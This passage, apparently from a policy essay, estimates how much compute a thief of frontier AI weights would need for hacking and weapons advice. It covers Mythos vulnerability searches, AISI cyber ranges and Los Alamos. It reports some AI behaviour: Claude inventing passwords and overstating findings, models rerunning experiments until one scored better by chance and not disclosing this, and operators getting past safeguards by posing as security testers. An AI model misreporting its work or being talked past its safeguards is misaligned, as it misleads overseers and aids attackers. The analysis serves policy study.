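Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

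Anthropic did not publish the number of tokens, but it reported several requests per second at the busiest times. Suppose there were five requests per second, each with 2,000 tokens of new input and 500 of output. A model like Kimi K3 would need one or two servers at the efficiency of DeepSeek's service, or 17 at the efficiency of Lambda's small test. A group with fewer servers could have attacked the same targets more slowly.

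The campaign ended because Anthropic was monitoring Claude's use. The operators had got Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms who were testing their clients' defenses, but their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives an idea of how much a thief would gain by escaping the developer's safeguards. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary customers of Claude Opus 5.5. Without them, the model completed 34.

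### What the search for one flaw cost

The 2025 campaign relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. By April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find previously unknown software flaws and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it. In each agent run, Anthropic gave the model a program on an isolated computer and a short request to find a security flaw. Different runs focused on different files, starting with the most promising. Another copy of the model then filtered out reports of trivial problems.

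About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. One of them found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. That run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight".

Nobody knew in advance which run would succeed, so anyone who wants the flaw has to pay for the failures too. At an average of $20 per run and a success rate of one in 1,000,

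expected cost = $20 ÷ 0.001 = $20,000

Someone with $50 could pay for two average runs, which would have a 0.2 percent chance of finding the flaw. A 90 percent chance would take about 2,300 runs, or $46,000. These estimates rest on a single success, so the real cost could be several times higher or lower. The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, so charging all of it to one flaw slightly understates what the model achieved for the money.

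Other tasks cost similar amounts. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost about $10,000. Writing an exploit for a known Linux flaw cost less than $1,000 in one case and less than $2,000 in another. None of these figures includes the researchers' salaries.

### From dollars to server-days

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $20,000 buys 800 million input tokens or 160 million output tokens. If the model reads four tokens for each one it writes, as in Lambda's test, $20,000 buys 356 million input tokens and 89 million output tokens.

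The table converts that mix into server-days, where a server-day is the work one server does in a day. Mythos Preview's size is secret, so the table has one row for a model like Kimi K3 and one for a larger hypothetical model.

| Parameters used per token | Server-days at DeepSeek's efficiency | Server-days at Lambda's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 104 billion (Kimi K3) | 0.6 | 7 |
| 400 billion (hypothetical) | 2 | 27 |

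Even at 27 server-days, a fleet of ten servers would finish the whole OpenBSD search in less than three days.

The number of tokens is also uncertain. Anthropic may not have used the list price for its $20,000 figure. An agent also rereads the same files many times, and companies charge much less for text they have already processed. For Mythos 5.2, a later version, such text costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8, according to CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending. If rereading made up much of the bill, the model handled far more tokens than calculated, though most of the extra ones needed little new computation.

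A later experiment provides a check that does not depend on prices. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Mythos Preview on 18 flaws in the Firefox browser. The model had three attempts to trigger each flaw and three to write an exploit for it, with a limit of three million tokens per attempt. It produced eight working exploits from at most 108 attempts, or 324 million tokens. With the same mix of input and output, a model like K3 would need between 0.4 and five server-days to process that many tokens.

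Prices have since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 for input and $40 for output, so the tokens for the OpenBSD search would now cost $6,400. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newer model is also better at finding flaws. But the number of servers needed may not have fallen as much as the price, because newer models can use more tokens per task.

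### Why a few flaws can be enough

An elite unit that wants to get into one defense ministry needs a flaw in software the ministry uses and a way to reach it. Finding a thousand more flaws in other software wouldn't help. The unit also has reason to use its best exploits sparingly, because each use gives someone a chance to notice the flaw and fix it.

By the table's figures, searching 50 programs a year as thoroughly as Anthropic searched OpenBSD would take the unit between 28 and 1,330 server-days, so four servers running all year would be enough even in the worst case. If each search produced 40 findings and an expert needed a day to assess each one, the unit would have 2,000 days of work, enough for about nine people, so it would run short of experts before chips.

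For a criminal gang that wants to extort money from thousands of companies, both income and use of the model grow with the number of victims. A cap on chips would therefore hurt such a gang much more than it would hurt the unit.

### Limits that more chips would not remove

The unit would still need skilled people, though perhaps fewer than before. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. But Xiao and colleagues point out that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which their tests did not cover. The British government's AI Security Institute tested more of an attack on simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations.

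Many exploits also work only for someone who already has some access. The Firefox exploits attacked one part of the browser without the barriers that normally surround it. The Windows exploits that Xiao and colleagues obtained gave full control of a computer to someone who could already run programs on it. Several thousand scans of Linux found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but Linux's other defenses kept Mythos Preview from turning any of them into a working remote exploit. That was in April, and later models may do better.

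People also have to check the model's findings. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reviewers examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both the model and the programmers who maintain the software had assessed. The model rated 91.5 percent of them as serious, compared with 51.3 percent for the programmers.

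An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the software, where failure has few consequences. Mistakes on a live network are riskier for the attacker. If a model invents passwords, as Claude did in 2025, the failed logins may alert the victim's security staff.

### Can defenders find the flaws first?

Supporters of chip controls can reasonably reply that the model's owner still has the model after a theft, along with far more chips than the thief. The owner and its allies could search all the important software for vulnerabilities first and fix them, leaving few useful ones for the thief's copy to find. On this view, the controls matter because they preserve the defenders' lead in computing power.

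Project Glasswing tests this idea in practice. Anthropic announced it on the day it published the Mythos results, and gave early access to the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use, enough for 5,000 searches like the one on OpenBSD. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

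Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, The Hacker News reported. Anthropic verified another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Some owners fixed their own code quickly. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, and Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

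Fixing has been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14 percent, and some had asked the company to slow down. That count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the latest figures, from the end of November, are no better, with 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, or 12 percent.

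VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Garrity, gives a harsher outside count. It reports that Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings as of November 2, but that its public ledger listed only 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed. Dividing the fixes by the total would be misleading, because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the findings. The ledger may also miss fixes, since in September it showed 202 while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. VulnCheck has a stake in the subject because it sells data about software flaws, but Anthropic also reports a backlog. It had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, and people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). When it announced a wider defense program the same day, Anthropic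 (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

Anthropic also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which saves its reviewers time but gives the maintainers more work. It had sent 1,129 by late May and nearly 5,000 by November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of the reports and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws.

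More computing power helps defenders find flaws, but it does much less to get them fixed. Let f be the share of the thief's flaws that defenders also find, and p the share of those that they patch on the target's machines before the thief attacks. Then

share of flaws the thief can still use = 1 − f × p

If defenders find 95 percent of the flaws and patch 12 percent of those in time, the thief can still use 89 percent. Having enough chips to find every flaw would lower this only to 88 percent. If defenders could patch 90 percent of the flaws they found, the thief could use less than 15 percent.

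Even that might not protect a particular target. If a thief starts with five flaws, any one of which would let them into the target's network, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one remains unpatched, assuming that defenders find and patch each flaw independently. In practice, defenders would probably patch the most dangerous flaws first, which would lower the thief's chances.

Some experts doubt that Mythos makes as much difference as these numbers imply. The security writer Bruce Schneier (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*) rejects the claim that it is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic has released too few details for others to check. If Schneier is right, a thief would gain less by stealing Mythos. VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic. This is evidence that not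 every flaw gets used in an attack, but it is weaker evidence about elite units, which try to keep their attacks secret and might need only two flaws.

### The delay before a patch arrives

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly a model can use that information. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The patches had been public in Firefox's source code for a median of 19 days before users received them in a new version.

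For Windows, the researchers gave the model 21 patches without the source code, and it again produced eight working exploits. These cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Assuming the same mix of tokens as before, the work would take between 0.4 and five server-days for a model like K3. The larger hypothetical model would need at most 21 server-days, or about two days on ten servers. Microsoft's automatic patching service for organizations typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of a customer's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

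Many organizations are slower. Moody's found that they typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as Poireault's magazine reported in October. Hospitals and factories may have equipment they can update only during planned maintenance, or not at all.

The defenders' greater computing power helps little during this delay, because they already know about the flaw. It can even help the thief for a while, because defenders who find more flaws publish more patches, and each patch gives someone with a running copy and a few days a clue to another flaw. After Glasswing began, one of the first releases from Palo Alto Networks, a partner in the project, had more than five times as many patches as usual.

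Software makers can shorten the delay. Mozilla now publishes minor Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month. Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with serious flaws, starting in January 2027, though this will also expose any flaws they fail to fix in time. Developers can also remove code that attackers could reach and few users need. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an effort to do this in 25 open-source projects.

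Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, because developers will use models to fix flaws before they release new software. That seems plausible for a company like Mozilla, which writes its own software and can send updates straight to its users. It will take much longer to protect a power station that runs 15-year-old equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists, and an elite unit can choose to attack that power station instead.

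## How long agent runs raise the compute per task: the British cyber range

Four servers are enough for the elite unit only if each of its searches needs about as little compute as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. An agent that takes over a whole network, or does an engineer's work for a month, may use far more tokens than one that looks for a flaw in a single program. If the difference is large enough, a few servers will not be enough, and chip controls will limit what the thief can do.

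### How the tokens multiply

Three things increase the number of tokens a task takes. The model may reason at length before it answers. It may also work through many steps, and because its only memory between steps is the text it is given, it has to reread a growing record of its work each time. The operator may also run the same task many times and keep the best result.

Suppose a model answers a simple question by reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200. With reasoning, it writes 2,000. As an agent, it does this 200 times, and each step adds 3,000 tokens to the record: 1,000 of new results and 2,000 of its own writing. Over the whole run it rereads

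3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 199) ≈ 59.7 million tokens

The operator then makes ten attempts.

| | Tokens written | New tokens read | Old tokens reread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |
| With reasoning | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 200 steps | 400,000 | 200,000 | 59.7 million |
| Ten attempts | 4 million | 2 million | 597 million |

The amount of text the model writes has grown by a factor of 10 × 200 × 10, or 20,000. The total, including everything the model reads and rereads, has grown about 500,000-fold. Rereading increases with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the rereading.

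Reusing intermediate results would cut the server time for all ten attempts from nearly 15 hours to about 16 minutes, because the server would compute only the new tokens at each step instead of processing the whole record again. These estimates assume the efficiency of DeepSeek's service, at which a server running a model like Kimi K3 can read about 990 million new tokens a day or write about 455 million.

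Anthropic's prices reflect the same saving. At its rates for Claude Mythos 5.2, one attempt of 200 steps would cost about $30, or $495 if the company charged full price for rereading.

Reuse takes up memory. DeepSeek's V3 uses 70 kilobytes per token, so a record of 600,000 tokens occupies 42 gigabytes, and ten such records would fill three H200 chips. Operators can save memory by having the model replace older parts of the record with a summary, but the summary may omit a detail the model needs later.

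### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far agents get in a long attack. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to complete control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, including everything it rereads, and its score is the number of steps it completes.

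In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times. By August, the best American models were finishing six or seven times out of ten, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested Kimi K3 with AISI. K3 finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average.

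These differences affect how many chips an attacker needs. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success is

attempts = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 29 attempts for K3, nine for the first version of Mythos Preview and three for a model that succeeds seven times in ten. A better model needs fewer attempts, so stealing one can make up for a shortage of chips.

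The Last Ones has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with access to the network. On a real network the attempts would not be independent, because an attacker who fails and sets off alarms may not get a second chance, however many chips are available. Repeated attempts would be useful mainly for practice on a copy of the target's software.

AISI has since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took five hours and 18 minutes and an estimated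 $50 of computing. It adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that nobody was defending the network.

### What another doubling buys

A low token limit can hide a model's abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. In an earlier study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of a set of shorter hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

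That study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points:

success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the line continued, a 50 percent success rate would take about 660 million tokens per attempt, and 90 percent would take 113 billion. Nobody has shown that the line continues that far, but the example illustrates how quickly the number of tokens needed grows at high success rates.

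This relation supports both sides of the argument about chip controls. A thief who insists on a high success rate on a very hard task will soon run out of servers, but the model's owner also gets diminishing returns from adding servers. In AISI's example, an owner who uses ten times as many tokens on a task as the thief raises the success rate by 18 percentage points. That could decide a direct contest, but it is a much smaller advantage than the tenfold difference in tokens.

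With a limit of 50 million tokens, the runs cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Many presumably ended before they reached the limit, which lowers the average. But a full 100-million-token run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost only about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI does not break down these costs, but an average of 85 cents per million tokens makes sense if most of the tokens were reused input.

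Irregular proposed deciding when to stop a run by using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget for each run is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. A thief short of chips would do best to stop each run near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, then start a new one.

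### Tasks that level off

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other kinds of work benefit from more tokens in the same way. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than usual on five tests, let them submit repeated answers, and compared the results with the models' earlier results at the usual budget.

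| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at the command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
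| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The low gains on the two software tests are not very informative, because their budgets were already large and were only increased slightly. HealthBench is a better example of a task that levels off, since giving the models about 600 times as many tokens barely improved their results. But on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

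McFadyen and colleagues think the difference may be whether a model can use the extra tokens to search, revise and check its work. An agent can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it has no comparable way to check whether its medical advice is good. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was correct, but by only nine when they didn't.

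Much intelligence analysis probably resembles the medical test. A model that has read a minister's mail and written its assessment can reason for another million tokens, but it can't learn from the mail whether the assessment is right. The uses most likely to need more than a few running copies are therefore those whose results a computer can check, such as hacking, programming and mathematics.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. The ten short attempts did better on average on all five tests, raising the success rate from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63 to 65 percent on FrontierMath. This method counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, so an operator who cannot tell which attempt is right would gain less. The advantage was also smaller for newer models, and three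 of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. If this trend continues, owners of many chips will lose some of the advantage over a thief that they get from running more attempts at once.

### A year's worth of training

More inference can also make up for a weaker model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the security company XBOW found an agent based on GPT-5.5 often matched or beat Mythos Preview at lower cost when given more time.

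Ord's rule of thumb counts a tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which is about a fivefold increase (10^0.7 ≈ 5). If a thief can use only a tenth as much inference compute per task as the owner, the stolen model would therefore perform roughly as if it had been pre-trained with a fifth of the compute. Ord cites an estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, the thief would be set back by about one year of pre-training growth.

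In the studies behind Ord's rule, estimates of what a tenfold increase in inference is worth range from a threefold to a tenfold increase in pre-training, so the setback could be anywhere from about eight months to 17. The value of extra inference also varies by task. Ord expected it to help most with work that takes people a long time or whose results can be checked objectively, which fits what McFadyen and colleagues later found.

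A national shortage of chips does not automatically produce a shortage per task, because an agency can concentrate its chips on a few problems.

### A week of runs on ten servers

To estimate how many runs like those on The Last Ones a small fleet could complete, suppose each run uses the full 100 million tokens, of which the model writes one million and reads 99 million. Suppose also that 95 percent of the tokens it reads are reused, which is about the rate researchers have measured for coding agents. The server then has to process about five million new input tokens and write one million.

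At the efficiency of DeepSeek's service, a model like K3 would need

5/990 + 1/455 ≈ 0.0072 server-days

for each run. At the efficiency of Lambda's two-server test, it would need about 0.1. In a week, ten servers would therefore complete between 700 and 9,700 runs. The upper figure is optimistic, because long records slow down writing and fill the memory that the server needs for other requests. With the larger hypothetical model, which uses 400 billion parameters per token, the range is about 180 to 2,500.

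Even at 700 runs a week, the fleet would complete The Last Ones 210 times if three in ten runs succeeded, as in April. A human expert needs 20 hours to complete it once, so the same work would take 105 experts a 40-hour week.

These estimates depend heavily on reuse. If the thief's engineers could not get reuse to work with the stolen model, the ten servers would complete only 36 to 685 runs. That loss is about as large as the difference between Lambda's efficiency and DeepSeek's, and good engineers could avoid it without buying any chips.

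### Where a use stops being low-volume

AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. These figures vary a lot, and AISI has tested the pattern only on hacking and software. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

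With the same shares of writing and reuse as before, ten servers could complete the following number of attempts in a week.

| Tokens per attempt | At Lambda's efficiency | At DeepSeek's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 700 | 9,700 |
| 1 billion | 70 | 970 |
| 10 billion | 7 | 97 |
| 100 billion | Less than 1 | 10 |

Whether this is enough depends on how many tasks the team has and how often it tries each one:

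servers needed = tasks per week × attempts per task × tokens per attempt ÷ tokens one server handles in a week

One server handles between 7 billion and 97 billion tokens a week in this sense, most of them reused. If a team has ten tasks a week and makes ten attempts at each, ten servers limit each attempt to somewhere between 0.7 billion and 10 billion tokens. With three dozen servers, the limit is between 2.5 billion and 35 billion.

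The argument that hard tasks need more chips is correct for work that would take a skilled person a week or more on AISI's scale, but it is wrong by a wide margin for tasks that take a person a day or two, like The Last Ones. A team that wants a hundred attempts a week at month-long projects is a bulk user of compute, even if it has only ten members.

The team can also use more tokens per attempt by waiting longer or making fewer attempts. If it makes one attempt at each task instead of ten, it can use ten times as many.

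Time also limits very long runs, and additional servers do little to shorten them because each step depends on the one before. A run of 10 billion tokens in which the model writes 100 million takes 55 days at 21 tokens per second. The model's owner has to wait too, unless the work divides into parts that agents can do at the same time. Faster hardware does shorten the wait. The same run takes about three days at 370 tokens per second, the speed vLLM reached with K3 on 16 of Nvidia's newest chips. For this kind of work, controls on the quality of chips may therefore hinder the thief more than controls on their number.

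### When the agent needs its own chips

AI research can outgrow a small fleet with far fewer tokens, because the agent also needs chips for its experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could discover a new training method by themselves. Epoch AI gave 3,000 chip-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

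Neither model came close to matching the human method, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training, and Fable 5's did not help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and neither write-up made this clear. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it.

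The 3,000 chip-hours come to about 16 server-days, so ten servers could supply them in less than two days. Poor judgment held the models back in this test more than a shortage of chips did, and more experiments might only have given them more lucky results to report.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible (METR 2026). The agents had constant use of four servers with H100s. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, though METR thought its setup encouraged too many experiments. The agents were better value than human engineers only up to a budget of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model.

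Training NanoGPT took less than two minutes, but METR notes that researchers may not learn whether a change to a frontier model's pre-training works until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. A thief who wants the stolen model to help design its successor would face similar costs, so chip controls still limit this use. The limit could become more important as models get better at research, because a thief without chips for experiments would waste much of a good automated researcher's ability.

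### As costs fall

As tasks come to need less compute, a fixed cap on chips prevents fewer of them. Suppose better software and more efficient models cut the server time for a task to a third each year. A task that needs 90 servers today would need ten in two years, so a cap that allowed only ten servers would delay the task by two years.

The cost of simulated attacks has been falling quickly. Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average, at about $85 per attempt. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a better-protected network, and its quickest run cost $50. But comparing prices alone can mislead. A full run of The Last Ones with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost only $1.19, but it completed fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time.

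A thief gets only part of these savings. Better serving software makes the stolen model cheaper to run, but the thief would have to steal again to get newer models that need fewer tokens for the same task.

Meanwhile, people will want to do longer tasks. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models reliably do hacking tasks that take a person about 14 hours, up from about two. It also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. An attack like The Last Ones will therefore need a shrinking share of a small fleet, but the most ambitious projects at any given time may still need more servers than a thief has.

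## Advice to weapons designers: OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Experts can benefit from a frontier model by asking it questions, without leaving it to work alone for days. American nuclear weapons scientists already do this. Since 2025, an OpenAI model has run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The arrangement is legal, and OpenAI delivered the weights itself. But a foreign weapons laboratory could use stolen weights in much the same way, so the case helps show how many chips such a laboratory would need and how useful the advice would be.

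### A model delivered in briefcases

OpenAI announced the agreement on January 30, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile.

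Most of the uses OpenAI listed concerned basic science, disease, energy and detecting threats. OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. For this work it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on safety from its researchers with security clearances. In its own announcement the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said more directly that the purpose was national security research.

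In May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a newer model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Joshua Keating, April 2026). Scientists at first used the model for many kinds of research. By late August, Venado was on a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said its purposes included studying aging plutonium and protecting against biological threats. The acting head of NNSA said the agency was also using AI to analyze diagnostic data, plan experiments and run its facilities. Vox reports that the move to the secure network was meant to allow weapons research. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, spoke of making weapons components cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture.

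Even with OpenAI's help, almost four months passed between the agreement and the delivery, and it took about three more to get the model running on a classified network. A thief would have to manage without OpenAI's engineers. Still, the installation shows that a frontier model can run in a building its developer doesn't own, on computers with no internet connection.

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each with an AI chip of the same generation as the H100. The laboratory also uses the machine for simulations, and neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has said how many chips run the model, how many people use it or how many questions they ask. The size of o3 is also secret. If o3 takes up as much memory as Kimi K3, one running copy needs about 24 chips with the H100's memory, or less than 1 percent of the machine. The laboratory may well run several copies, since Gary Grider, its director for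 high-performance computing, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming.

### Twenty questions a day

People use the model as a chatbot on their desktop computers, so their own time limits how much they can ask. Someone who asks 20 questions in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes to write each question, read the answer and decide whether to believe it. Few people could ask many more and still use the answers.

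Suppose 100 designers each ask 20 questions a day. For each question, the model reads 40,000 tokens of documents and earlier conversation, and writes 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that nobody reads. That comes to 80 million tokens read and 20 million written per day. If the questions arrived evenly around the clock, a model like Kimi K3 running at the efficiency of DeepSeek's service would need

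80/990 + 20/455 ≈ 0.12 servers

The designers ask all their questions during working hours, so answering them takes about 0.37 servers, three times as many as if the questions were spread evenly over the day. At the efficiency of Lambda's small test, it would take about five servers.

| People asking | Questions per day | Servers at DeepSeek's efficiency | Servers at Lambda's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
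| 10 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 4 | 47 |

Even the smallest teams need enough servers to hold the model, which for K3 means one or two recent ones. The last figure in the table is too high, because a fleet of 47 servers would run more efficiently than Lambda's two. In 2025 a Chinese military laboratory requested sixteen H100s, or two servers, which is a fleet in this range.

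OpenAI said the US national laboratories have about 15,000 scientists. If each asked 20 questions a day, answering them all would take 56 servers at DeepSeek's efficiency. That is about 450 chips, less than a fifth of the number in Venado. Each person could therefore have used few tokens and demand would still have overwhelmed Los Alamos, because three large laboratories shared one machine that was also used for other work.

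A designer can use more tokens by handing the model a whole problem instead of asking it a question. If each of the 100 designers started one agent run of 100 million tokens every working day, ten servers could handle the resulting 500 runs a week. If each run took a billion tokens, the team might have to ration them. So the advice may stop being low-volume when designers delegate work to the model instead of asking questions and reading the answers.

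### The first public result

For more than a year, the public learned almost nothing about what the model had achieved. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) confirms that its models were on Venado but gives no results from them. The laboratory had credited Venado with breakthroughs in materials science and other fields during its first year, but did not link any of them to OpenAI's model.

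In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI and partly 3D-printed. The vehicle, which is not itself a weapon, measures the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. Scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah in May. NNSA says the method was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing.

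These numbers are hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the cost or the time in absolute terms, or say how much of the saving came from AI and how much from 3D printing. Brandon Williams, who heads the agency, wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the designers had used a commercial frontier model on classified computers. He did not name the model, so it may or may not have been OpenAI's.

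Besides the chatbot, the designers used two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, a Livermore machine that is one of the fastest in the world. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* says the lab's part was using AI to optimize the payload, along with advanced modeling and simulation. A thief with ten servers could run the model but not the simulations behind the design.

This is a fair argument for controls on computing. If the value of AI in weapons design comes mostly from directing large simulations, a state with few chips will get much less of it. NNSA (2026) seems to expect both kinds of work to grow, because its next two supercomputers at Los Alamos, due in full service in 2027 and 2028, will run both simulations and AI agents.

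An established nuclear state already has computers for simulation, and stealing a language model would not give it more. Simulations also depend on data. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Los Alamos uses the results to check and improve its models of how weapons behave. Someone who stole OpenAI's weights from the company would not get these results, and more chips would not replace them.

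### What trials with novices found

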